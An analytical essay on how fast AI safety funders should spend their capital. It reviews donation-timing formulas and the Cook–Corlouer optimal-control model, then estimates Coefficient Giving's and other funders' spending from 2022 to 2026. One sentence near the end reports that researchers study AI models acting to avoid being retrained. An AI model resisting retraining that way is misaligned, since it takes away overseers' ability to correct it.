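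With a median AGI date of 2050, the best schedule peaked at about 3% a year near that date. With a median 100 years away, the donors would spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, they would spend only 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hadn't appeared. The hazard formula gives 6% to 11% for the same ten-year median.

Part of the difference comes from the value Dickens gave to money left after AGI. In an earlier draft, that money was worth nothing, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade. When timelines were short and investment returns low, they spent a little each decade and then the rest of the budget all at once, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk.

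William Kiely, a commenter, preferred the draft version of the model. He argued that a bit more capital at the end hardly matters if friendly AGI leads to an astronomically good future, yet in the published model, enough extra capital can outweigh a slightly higher risk of extinction. Dickens replied that he had changed the model to get a stronger result, since donors should obviously spend a lot on safety if they can't use the money for anything else. He didn't claim that the new version was more accurate. Kiely's objection seems right for a fund that exists only to prevent a catastrophe. The model is now mostly of historical interest because it uses ten-year steps, and many people's median estimates for AGI are less than ten years away.

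### Equal gifts until arrival

Five years later, Dickens took a simpler approach when deciding how fast to empty his own donor-advised fund. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) assumes that money stops mattering at the "singularity" and that a donor who knew the date would give the same amount every year until then. Early gifts can have compounding effects and late gifts benefit from better information, so a donor who can't tell which matters more might as well spread donations evenly over time.

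The donor doesn't know the date, so Dickens averages the schedules. If the singularity is equally likely to come in 5 or 10 years, the donor puts half the money on a five-year schedule of 20% a year and half on a ten-year schedule of 10% a year. Together they pay 15% of the starting fund each year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. In general, if p(t) is the probability that the singularity comes in year t, the gift in year T is

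the sum of p(t)/t over all t from T onwards

If the two possible dates are 2 and 6 years away, the donor gives 33% a year for two years and then 8% a year for four. The average wait falls by a little under half, from 7.5 years to 4, but the first gift more than doubles. Three-quarters of that first gift comes from the two-year schedule.

If returns are logarithmic and there is no interest or discounting, the best plan is to make each year's giving proportional to the chance that the singularity hasn't happened yet. This gives a flatter schedule than averaging schedules does, though averaging is still a sensible rule of thumb.

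| Equally likely dates | Dickens's rule, up to the early date | Dickens's rule, after it | Logarithmic optimum, up to the early date | Logarithmic optimum, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 years | 15% | 5% | 13% | 7% |
| 2 or 6 years | 33% | 8% | 25% | 13% |

Using Dickens's rule does little harm, about as much as losing 2% of the fund in the 5-or-10 case and 6% in the 2-or-6 case.

Following his advice to recalculate before each donation causes a stranger problem. In the 5-or-10 case, the donor learns nothing new until year five, so the plan shouldn't change before then. But each recalculation splits the remaining money evenly again, which moves some of it from the ten-year schedule to the five-year one. Yearly gifts rise from 15% of the original fund to 21% by year five, by which time the donor has given away 85% of the fund instead of 75%. The logarithmic schedule stays the same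 however often the donor recalculates.

Under Dickens's rule, a donor with a median timeline of seven years gives about 20% in the first year and less each year after. A donor who was certain of seven years would give 14%, so uncertainty speeds up giving. Dickens first modeled the timeline with a log-normal distribution, in which arrival in half the median time is as likely as arrival in twice the median time, and very long waits are rare. He also tried a Pareto distribution, which makes long waits more likely. Giving started higher and tapered off quickly with the Pareto distribution, and was more spread out with the log-normal.

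The width of the distribution also affects the best spending rate. In the log-normal version, a donor who is 68% confident that arrival is between 4.2 and 11.5 years away should give about 16% in the first year, compared with about 22% if that range is 2.6 to 19 years. The Pareto version needs a minimum wait, which Dickens set at three years. That rules out arrival before May 2029, although the Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI by March 2028 at 25%.

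Dickens left out investment returns, which a commenter called OscarD considered a serious omission. OscarD thought it reasonable to expect returns of 50–100% a year, given how well hedge funds that bet on AI had done. He suggested that AI and related industries might make up about 3% of the world's capital today and could grow to most of it, which would multiply an investor's money about 30 times in a decade. That is about 41% a year, below his range, but he thought more targeted bets could do better.

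Dickens normally assumes a 5% return after inflation, and he said using that figure would barely affect the model. He replied that a donor can either extrapolate from the market's long history, which gives about 5%, or have a specific reason to expect AI stocks to beat the market. A few excellent years aren't such a reason, because other investors have seen them too. Stocks that do very well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards.

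Neither of them discussed whether a high return would lead the donor to spend faster or slower. Under Dickens's rule, a higher return means giving more now, because equal yearly gifts from a faster-growing fund are larger from the start. If the donor gives at the start of each year, a 5% return raises the first gift in the 5-or-10 case from 15% to 17%, and a 50% return raises it to 36%. Under the hazard formula, the answer depends on the curvature, η. With a 3-year median, raising the return from 5% to 50% increases the best spending rate from 15% to 37% when η = 2 and leaves it at 24% when η = 1. When η = 0.5, the rate drops from 43% to below zero, which means there is no best schedule.

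## What does the most detailed model of AI safety spending recommend?

In October 2022 Cook and Corlouer published a model that includes what the money buys, which the formulas in the last section leave out. In the model, a single funder controls all the capital meant for reducing risks from AI. Each year it splits its spending between research, which lasts, and influence over AI developers, which fades. Both raise the probability that AGI goes well. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% on some views about timelines and how difficult it is to make AGI go well.

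They estimate that the actual spending rate is 3% or less a year. Open Philanthropy, for instance, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, a little under 3% of the roughly $3 billion they assumed it had committed to the cause.

### Money, research and influence

The model tracks the funder's capital (M), its research (R) and its influence (I). Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models, which are the things that would help if the funder had complete control of the AI system. Influence is the control it actually has over how companies build AGI, whether through personal connections or through laws. The three stocks change as follows:

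dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^(η_R) · R^(α_R) + λ_R·R

dI/dt = x_I^(η_I) · I^(α_I) · c + λ_I·I

Capital grows at the rate r and falls by what the funder spends each year on research (x_R) and influence (x_I). The returns exponents, η_R and η_I, determine how fast returns diminish. With η_R = 0.3, doubling the year's research spending produces 23% more research. A higher exponent means that returns diminish more slowly, the reverse of curvature, which is the η in the earlier formulas. An exponent of 0.3 corresponds to a curvature of 0.7, because the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.7.

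If α_R is positive, research already done makes new research cheaper, perhaps because more people can work in parallel. If it is negative, progress increasingly depends on a few hard problems that few people can solve. The exponent α_I works the same way for influence. The λ terms are yearly rates of decay, with negative values. (The report prints a minus sign in front of λ_I, but because its value for λ_I is negative, this would make influence grow by itself.) The factor c is the influence a dollar buys compared with 2015, and it falls as competition for influence grows.

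Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness:

S = [γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ measures how easily research and influence can substitute for each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is very negative, the scarcer of the two limits preparedness, and adding more of the other hardly helps.

The probability that AGI goes well, if it arrives at a given moment, is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

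Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds, and l is the steepness of the curve. The report prints only the denominator, which would give probabilities above 1. The funder then maximises

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−δt) dt

where p(t) is its AI timeline. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it goes well, marks the result down slightly, and adds up the years. The discount rate δ covers other catastrophes and anything else that would make the funder's work irrelevant.

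Users set S₀ indirectly by giving the probability of success if AGI arrived this year. This estimate should cover only the cases where safety work could affect the outcome. Cases where AGI would go well or badly whatever anyone does change U but not the best spending schedule.

### The inputs

Cook supplied the estimates, which Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse, after thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

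| Input | Default | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $4bn | $1bn to $15bn |
| Growth of capital (r) | 20% a year, falling towards 8.5% | 5% to 40% at first, 3% to 15% eventually |
| Discount rate (δ) | 2% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Returns exponent, research (η_R) | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns exponent, influence (η_I) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of existing research (α_R) | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
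| Effect of existing influence (α_I) | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Decay of research (λ_R) | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 |
| Decay of influence (λ_I) | −0.25 | −3 to −0.15 |
| Influence per dollar (c) | 1 in 2015, 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 | eventually 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Weight on research (γ) | 0.6 | none given |
| Substitutability (ρ) | 0.3 | none given |
| Success if AGI arrived in 2022 | 10%, with steepness 0.15 | none given |

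The 20% growth rate is much higher than a market return because it includes money from new donors. Cook estimated that money in the effective altruism movement had risen from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022, and assumed that about 15% of it would go to AI safety.

The model assumes that half of any influence disappears in 2.8 years, while research takes about 23 years to lose half its value. The research figure looks optimistic. Cook guessed that 1% to 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI didn't come until 2050, which implies yearly decay of 3% to 12%, and the model uses 3% by default. Influence also becomes about 30 times more expensive than it was in 2022, so the funder has reason to buy it early, before the price rises, but also to buy it late, so that less of it decays.

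### Finding the best schedule

The authors used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole path over time. The method gives each stock a shadow price, the amount by which one more unit of it would raise U. Call these prices v_M, v_R and v_I. On the best schedule, the last dollar does equal good as research, as influence or as savings:

v_M = v_R · η_R · x_R^(η_R − 1) · R^(α_R) = v_I · η_I · x_I^(η_I − 1) · I^(α_I) · c

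The shadow price of money falls at the rate r, because a dollar held now grows at that rate. With the default α_R of zero, the shadow price of research is a sum over all the later dates on which AGI might arrive, each weighted by its probability, the share of the research that will still be useful then, and how much that research would raise the chance of success. Research bought early is available for more of the possible arrival dates, but the same money could buy more research after a few years of growth.

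The model starts with the funder's existing stocks and requires that no capital remain in 2100, when further research and influence have no value. A computer program searches for a spending schedule that meets these conditions. It may settle on a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the authors treat their estimated gains as lower bounds.

### The nine cases

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for median AGI dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and for three levels of difficulty. The table gives the average yearly spending rate for 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the gain in U over spending 2% a year on research and 2% a year on influence forever.

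| Difficulty | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 6% or 8% (5.85%) | 5% to 9% (1.55%) |

The bottom row shows ranges because the paper's text gives inconsistent figures. It lists both 8% and 6% for the hard case with a 2040 median, and 5%, 6.5% and 9% for the hard case with a 2050 median. The summary also lists gains of 15% to 50% over the community's projected spending, but six of the nine gains are below 15% and none reaches 40%. Elsewhere, the text puts the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at about 30%, twice the figure in the paper's table. These gains are all proportional, so a 15% gain on a one-in-four chance of success adds about four percentage points.

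Spending splits roughly evenly between research and influence in every case, though influence spending falls off faster after 2030 as its price rises.

With the default inputs, the fund grows by an average of roughly 14% a year until 2030, so a funder with a 2040 median and a problem of medium difficulty, spending 12% a year, would end the decade with more capital than it started with. Only the cases with a 2030 median, and to a lesser extent the easy cases with later medians, call for running the fund down. Spending 35% a year would leave less than a fifth of it after eight years.

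Because of the high growth rate, a funder that spends only its returns starts by spending 20% of its capital a year, and this rate gradually falls towards 8.5%. The best schedule is generally only 5% to 15% better than this approach.

### Why difficulty raises spending in one case and lowers it in another

With a 2030 median, a harder problem raises the best spending rate from 25% to 35%. But it cuts the rate by more than half with a 2040 median, and from 15% to between 5% and 9% with a 2050 median. The shape of the success curve probably explains both results. The figures below follow from the authors' inputs for each level of difficulty.

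| Difficulty | Success if AGI arrived in 2022 | Steepness (l) | Extra preparedness needed for even odds | Gain from the first extra unit | Gain from a unit at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 units | 3.8 points | 5 points |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units | 0.2 points | 1.25 points |

Spending $100 million on research in a year buys about four units of research. If the problem is easy, the funder is already near the steepest part of the curve, and extra preparedness will soon be worth less. If the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat part, where a small effort achieves very little, and each unit becomes about six times as valuable by the time the funder reaches the middle.

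If the problem is hard and the median forecast for AGI is 2030, the funder has to spend quickly, or AGI will probably arrive while the funder's chance of success is still low. With a hard problem but a later median, it can let its capital grow first. At the default rates, an untouched $4 billion becomes about $15 billion in ten years, which allows much more spending later. If the problem is easy and the median is late, the funder does better to spend early, because it can soon reach a high chance of success and keep it for all the years in which AGI might arrive.

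One odd result fits this explanation. In the hard case with a 2030 median, the paper's figures imply that spending a constant 4% does slightly better than spending the returns, although the best schedule spends 35%. A funder with a long way to go seems to do best by spending quickly, second best by saving, and worst by spending at a moderate rate.

The paper also looks for cases in which a funder should bet on AI arriving earlier or later than it expects. In its model, saving for a later arrival makes sense for a funder with a 2030 median when the chance of success in 2022 is only 0.1%, the discount rate is only 0.5%, and research can largely replace influence. A funder with a 2050 median should sometimes spend heavily at once, if influence is essential and is either decaying or becoming expensive quickly. The paper says this second bet deserves more study because the chance to make it would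 soon be gone.

### Which inputs matter

A higher discount rate raises early spending, as in the simpler models. Higher returns exponents also raise early spending. Exponents of 0.45 for research and 0.3 for influence led to faster spending than 0.15 and 0.1 because large yearly budgets wasted less money.

Slower growth of capital lowers the best spending rate in the model. If capital grows at a constant 5%, or at 10% falling to 5%, the funder should still spend faster than its capital grows and faster than the community was spending in 2022. With curvature below 1, the Ramsey formula instead gives a higher spending rate when the return is lower. The S-shaped curve may explain the difference, since a funder that expects to become rich also expects its last dollars to add little.

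Starting capital matters in a similar way. A funder with $400 million should save, while a funder with $40 billion should spend a much larger share of its capital each year than one with $4 billion, because it can quickly reach the steep part of the curve.

| Starting capital | U |
|---|---|
| $4m | 0.031 |
| $40m | 0.044 |
| $400m | 0.092 |
| $2bn | 0.219 |
| $4bn | 0.317 |
| $6bn | 0.386 |
| $40bn | 0.668 |

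Halving the capital from $4 billion to $2 billion lowers U by 31%, while having ten times as much capital only about doubles U. With medium difficulty and a 2040 median, replacing the constant 4% schedule with the best one raises U by 14.9%, so in that case a funder should care more about how much money the field has than about getting the schedule exactly right.

When research and influence are very poor substitutes, the funder has to spend fast to build influence, which starts out scarce. When they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research. In the model, spending should also be faster if research gets either cheaper (α_R = 0.5) or more expensive (α_R = −0.5) as it accumulates. The paper describes the second result as surprising and leaves it for later work. One possible reason is that a large late push buys less when each advance makes the next one harder, so there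 is less to gain from saving for it.

### The fire alarm

The nine cases assume that the funder never learns exactly when AGI will arrive. Another version adds the "fire alarm", with a default warning of six months. Cook chose six months by imagining a leading company that has built AGI but holds it back for safety, and estimating how long a less careful rival would take to catch up.

The funder can spend only 10% of its capital in that time, because it may doubt the alarm, have trouble selling assets, or be unable to move money fast enough. Cook also expected the money to achieve little, because panic could waste effort and the most useful research might happen inside a secretive company that outsiders can't reach. The returns exponents therefore fall to 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence.

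Even so, U is 36% higher than without an alarm. It is 56% higher if the funder can spend 20% of its capital over a full year. The alarm also raises the best spending rate before it goes off, although one might expect the funder to save for it.

The low exponents may be the reason. With an exponent of 0.05, spending $800 million a year on research during the alarm produces only 1.4 times as much as spending $1 million a year. The funder can therefore get most of the benefit of the alarm with very little money, and has little reason to save more for it. A donor who expects to buy enormous amounts of AI research labour near the end would reject such low exponents.

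Philip Trammell, whose work on patient giving appears above, found a more basic fault in the fire alarm equations. The value of spending after the alarm, compared with spending before it, depends on the unit of money. Suppose research spending is $800 million a year, and ignore the effect of existing research. The equations raise spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. In millions of dollars, 800^0.3 is 7.4 and 800^0.05 is 1.4, so a year of spending produces about 80% less after the alarm. In billions, 0.8^0.3 is 0.94 and 0.8^0.05 is 0.99, so it produces slightly more.

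Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm and so don't depend on this. A future version would keep the same exponent throughout and multiply the result by a constant. In a later comment, Cook called the original approach "subtly problematic" and said the corrected results had not been calculated. The 36% and 56% figures therefore deserve little weight.

Cook's remarks about the alarm also conflict. In the sensitivity test, the alarm raised earlier spending. But Cook wrote elsewhere that removing the alarm would probably raise the recommended rate, and that the main results are probably too high if good opportunities will exist after an alarm.

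### Allowing for uncertainty in every input

In late November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation to the report, as a commenter, Vasco Grilo, had suggested. The simulation repeatedly drew random values for nearly all the inputs at once, each from its plausible range, and let capital fall as well as rise. Cook used it to look for spending rules that did well on average.

The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best choice was about 8% until then and about 6% afterwards. Cook warned that the results came from few samples and were preliminary.

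These rates are far below the 25% to 35% recommended for a 2030 median. Part of the gap arises because a funder that must keep one rate for ever can't spend 30% a year, or it would have almost nothing left if AGI came late. The 8% figure for the years before 2030 is a fairer comparison, but it is still below the 12% for medium difficulty and a 2040 median.

Cook still concluded that the community was spending too little. But the 4% schedule that loses by up to 39.3% in the nine cases is within the range of the best constant rates here. The case for spending at a much higher rate therefore depends on being confident in short timelines or being willing to change the rate as evidence arrives.

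### A second model, built on capacity

Cook and Corlouer also built a model in which the funder's main stock is capacity, which includes skills, people and trust as well as money. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. The funder can use some of it for direct work, which they call "crunching", such as applying safety methods to current AI systems or asking developers for favours. Direct work raises the chance of success immediately but loses about 40% of its value each year.

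If the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, the funder should use no more than about 3% of its capacity a year at first. If the median is 2030, it should use 5% to 10%. Crunching peaks after the most likely arrival date, because capacity is still growing faster than the probability of arrival is falling. One forum commenter found this counterintuitive enough to wonder whether it refuted the model.

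The authors present this model as further support for higher spending, but the support is fairly weak because the two sets of percentages measure different things. A grant that trains researchers counts as spending in the main model but as building capacity in this one. Both versions also use a log-normal timeline, which gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first couple of years. The authors accept that giving AGI a higher chance of arriving that early would raise the initial spending rate.

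### What the model leaves out

The full model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and a five-minute guess at one can change the answer a lot. The authors encouraged funders to enter their own estimates. They thought the model's biggest weakness was its assumption that all safety research comes from the funder's own spending. If universities or AI companies do much of the work, the funder may not need to hurry, or its schedule may hardly matter. A user can approximate outside research, but only crudely, by raising the discount rate as if someone else might suddenly solve the problem.

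The model also keeps returns to spending the same from year to year. The authors thought funders in 2022 lacked both the staff to assess proposals and enough large, promising projects, so money would probably achieve more once grantmakers had built up the field. This favours starting more slowly than the model recommends. The authors considered making returns depend on the previous year's spending, so that a gradual rise would waste less than a sudden one, but left this out to keep the model manageable.

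The funder can't change the timeline in the model either. A grant that helped pass a law slowing AI development would only add influence. The authors doubted that funders could delay an early arrival of AI enough to matter, though they were less sure about later arrivals. The model also assumes that better AI doesn't speed up safety research and that spending on AI risk doesn't draw more investment into AI.

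One reader of the forum version was sure that lowering the funding bar far enough to reach these rates would be a terrible idea, and tried to work out which assumption was wrong. The model assumes an endless supply of grants, each slightly worse than the last, but funders might already be paying for everything that looks worthwhile. Much heavier spending could even do harm, for example by giving the movement a reputation for extravagance. The model leaves out this possibility because in its equations an extra dollar always adds at least a little research or influence.

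Trammell thought the general approach was right for someone who controls the field's whole budget, but that the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. A funder with only part of the budget has to consider how the others will respond. Trammell's own models account for this, which partly explains why he reached different conclusions. Cook called this a fair point. The project began with funding for work on AI outcomes that involve enormous suffering, a field with roughly one large funder. Cook still thought that treating the wider field as one actor worked well enough, because AI safety funders all want to avoid the same catastrophe.

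### The 2022 inputs four years later

Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up $17 billion, or 53%, of the $32.3 billion that Cook attributed to the movement. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the report came out. Without him, the total from the same sources is $15.3 billion, and growth since 2015 drops to about 6% a year, close to the 5% tested as a highly pessimistic case. Less capital and slower growth both lower the best spending rate in the model, while new wealth from AI companies now pushes it up.

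AGI timelines have shortened since the model was published. The median arrival date was 18 years away in the model's central case and about eight years away in its shortest, but is four years away in the recent Metaculus forecast. The shortest case also gave AGI only about a 2% chance of arriving within two years, whereas the recent forecast gives it a 25% chance by March 2028. Both changes favour faster spending, probably by more than the loss of FTX favours slower spending. For medium difficulty, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 raised the recommended spending rate from 12% to 30%, and none of the nine cases has timelines as short as today's forecast. The closest case is in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), an extension about the value of better forecasts that uses a median of 2027, five years ahead at the time.

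The model also treats safety research as separate from AI progress, which is harder to defend now that METR estimates AI has roughly doubled one company's rate of progress. If AI makes safety research cheaper each year, a funder gains more by waiting than the model implies, provided it can still spend the money in time. Cook has since argued that funders should give more aggressively because capital will most likely be useless after AGI, but agreed that dumping money at the last minute would be "a bit silly".

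If the price of influence is still rising quickly, funders should buy influence now. If most of the rise has already happened, the best time to buy has passed, and more of the money should go to research.

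## How much have AI safety funders spent since 2022?

Coefficient Giving spent about $80 million on AI risk in 2021. It expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. No other funder spends nearly as much, so its figures are the best guide to how fast the field's spending has changed.

| Year | All causes | AI safety commitments | AI safety payments (rough estimate) |
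|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $400m | $80m | unknown |
| 2022 | over $650m | no separate total | unknown |
| 2023 | over $750m | no separate total | unknown |
| 2024 | about $670m | $168m | unknown |
| 2025 | over $1bn | $351m | $260m |
| 2026 | at least $2bn | over $1bn expected | $680m |

The AI commitments for 2024 to 2026 are Coefficient's own figures. They cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (courses, fellowships and events that bring people into the field). The $80 million for 2021 is the figure Cook and Corlouer used for spending on AI risk, which may cover slightly different work. The last column assumes that Coefficient pays half of each year's commitments in the same year and half in the next. If it instead spreads the payments evenly over three years, it pays about $510 million in 2026.

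AI safety spending in 2022 and 2023 is hard to estimate. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the organisation gave over $650 million in 2022, including about $350 million to charities that GiveWell recommends. Up to then, roughly 30% of all its money had gone to its longtermist portfolio, which mostly aims to prevent global catastrophes. At that share, the portfolio would have received about $200 million in 2022, but this would also have funded pandemic prevention and community building. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that grants against catastrophic risks hadn't increased much yet, because the expansion in 2023 went more into staff than into funding. AI safety therefore probably received between $80 million and $200 million in each year.

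Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives smaller figures, $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, because it counts only technical safety research. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put the same work at roughly $50 million in 2024. If these sums are part of the wider series, as they seem to be, technical research accounts for about 60% of the increase in 2025. Coefficient's two most relevant funds list a larger total for 2025, about $400 million of public grants, though some of that may be for other catastrophic risks. The like-for-like rise from 2024 to 2026 is about sixfold, but comparing the $46 million for 2024 with the $1 billion for 2026 would make it look more than twentyfold.

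### Grants that last several years

Counting a multi-year grant in the year it is committed can make that year's spending look larger than it is. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If both grants count towards 2026, they add more than $138 million to that year's commitments. If they are paid in equal yearly installments, they come to about $58 million a year for the first two years and $23 million in the third.

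Stan (2026) reported a $36 million grant to Redwood in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. This might be the first year of the $70 million commitment, since it is about half that amount, but neither account links the two figures. Adding them could count the same money twice.

Multi-year totals can also hide growth. The Epoch grant is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch over the previous four years, so the earlier funding totaled less than $34 million, or less than $8.5 million a year. The new grant provides about $23 million a year, at least 2.7 times as much, which fits Epoch's plan to roughly triple its capacity.

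Single months are even less reliable than single years. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. At that pace it would commit over $4 billion a year, but it expects a total of just over $1 billion for 2026. The other eleven months of 2026 should average about $59 million, roughly double the 2025 average of $29 million a month.

### Other funders

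Several other funders also expect to give much more in 2026 than they did in 2025.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60m | $350m | twice the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250m | an outside estimate |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | its stated plan |
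| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $20m to $40m | its stated plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | an outside estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | nothing | $20m | an outside estimate |

These rows add up to about $490 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, but the true totals are probably lower. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that copies the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel of recommenders, gets its first money partly from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money is also in two other rows of the table. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that was an early investor in Anthropic, also gives to causes such as animal welfare, and its $100 million may include those grants.

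Some of the 2026 figures are also quite uncertain. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the $350 million estimate for 2026 assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation had announced about $130 million in grants by the summer.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the exception. Its 2026 budget is about the same as its 2025 budget, although many of Tallinn's stated priorities, such as speed limits and off-switches for AI, suit someone who thinks there is little time. Some of his money has moved to Lightcone Commons, so his own giving may have risen. The fund made 89 grants in 2025. It took applications for its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce the results between September and November.

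These totals exclude political donations. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 election cycle, about as much as Coefficient gave to technical safety research in all of 2024.

### Why did Coefficient speed up?

The first reason Coefficient gives is shorter timelines. Many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grantmaking also expects it sooner than before, citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies and daily use of the tools. In the March 2026 letter, Berger admitted that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had. He had started each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, but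 it had not.

This is a large change from where the organisation started. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 the organisation saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. A chance of exactly 10%, spread evenly over the twenty years, is a hazard rate of about 0.5% a year. With logarithmic returns, that hazard rate would add only half a percentage point to the best spending rate, while the recent Metaculus median adds about 18 points.

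In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Coefficient's other AI teams are organised by subject and hedge across different timelines, and the organisation thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

The timing fits the timelines explanation only loosely. The Metaculus median for AGI moved ten years earlier between October 2022 and February 2025, but Coefficient's AI giving only about doubled between 2021 and 2024. When Berger and Oehlsen wrote their essay in 2025, the median they cited had moved about three years later, to June 2033, yet Coefficient doubled its giving again in 2025. Coefficient may have taken a while to act on forecasts it had already partly accepted. In March 2025, Berger was still undecided about whether to advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster".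 A year later he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, though by May staff expected about $1 billion.

Better opportunities also contributed. As AI models became more capable, researchers could use real systems to study dangers they had previously only predicted, such as models acting to avoid being retrained. Early in 2025, Coefficient Giving concluded that technical safety research was now held back mainly by a lack of money and people, rather than a lack of useful ideas. It requested proposals, planning to give at least $40 million, and more than tripled its technical safety giving that year, a decision that a funder whose median AI timeline was 2060 could also have made.

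Spending also depends on the donors' own wishes. Coefficient first allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommended charities for 2026 and raised this to $1 billion in July. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives three reasons that don't involve AI timelines: Cari Tuna and Moskovitz have long wanted to spend faster, money does more good now because more donors are likely to arrive later, and charities need time to grow.

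This makes global health giving, such as for malaria nets and vaccines, a useful comparison for AI safety. The GiveWell budget for 2026 grew almost sixfold within the year, while AI commitments roughly tripled from the year before. If short timelines were the main cause of the 2026 increase, AI giving should have grown much faster than global health giving. Coefficient also says it is expanding its AI grants partly because it expects new donors to arrive. So a good part of the AI increase would probably have happened without short timelines, although Tuna and Moskovitz might want to spend faster partly because of AI, whatever the published reasons.

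### Asset values and new donors

A fund can also give more because it has become richer. Coefficient's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because of the price of Meta shares, and by March 2024 they had recovered about half of the loss. The fall and the collapse of FTX made Coefficient cautious just as AI was becoming a public issue. It paused new commitments in its catastrophic-risk programmes, then lifted the pause early in 2023 but kept a higher funding bar. The slow growth in its giving in those years is therefore weak evidence of what its staff believed about AI.

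It is less clear how much rising wealth has contributed since then. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their money invested in AI. If so, the progress that shortens their timelines also makes them richer, and outsiders would find it very hard to separate the two effects on their spending.

New donors explain little of the increase in Coefficient's AI funding. Funders other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money Coefficient raised or directed across all causes in 2024, and over $200 million of about $1 billion in 2025. But Coefficient's staff expected Good Ventures alone to provide about $1 billion for AI in 2026. New donors matter more across all the funders in the table, where Longview's donors and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 40% of the expected increase.

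### What share of the capital is this?

Cook and Corlouer recommended spending 5% to 35% of capital a year. To compare Coefficient's giving with that range, we need to know how much capital its donors intend for AI. Berger's reviews report how much the assets rose and fell, but not what they were worth.

Tuna and Moskovitz's plan to spend down their capital in their lifetimes allows a very rough estimate of its size. Early in 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending this required. It was then giving about $570 million a year. If the plan meant equal yearly payments for forty years at a 5% return, each would be 5.8% of the starting capital, which implies capital of about $10 billion.

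That figure now looks too low. Coefficient and Good Ventures have promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. If AI giving stays at $1 billion a year, these two causes alone will receive $7.5 billion over the three years. Reid expects Good Ventures' giving to global health to increase in the coming years, which suggests that it has well over $10 billion, rather than that it plans to run its capital down that fast.

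Nobody outside knows what part of this is for AI, so the table shows the spending rate for several possible amounts.

| Capital meant for AI safety | 2024 commitments | 2025 commitments | 2026 commitments | 2026 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3bn | 6% | 12% | 33% | 17–23% |
| $6bn | 3% | 6% | 17% | 8–11% |
| $10bn | 2% | 4% | 10% | 5–7% |
| $20bn | 1% | 2% | 5% | 3% |

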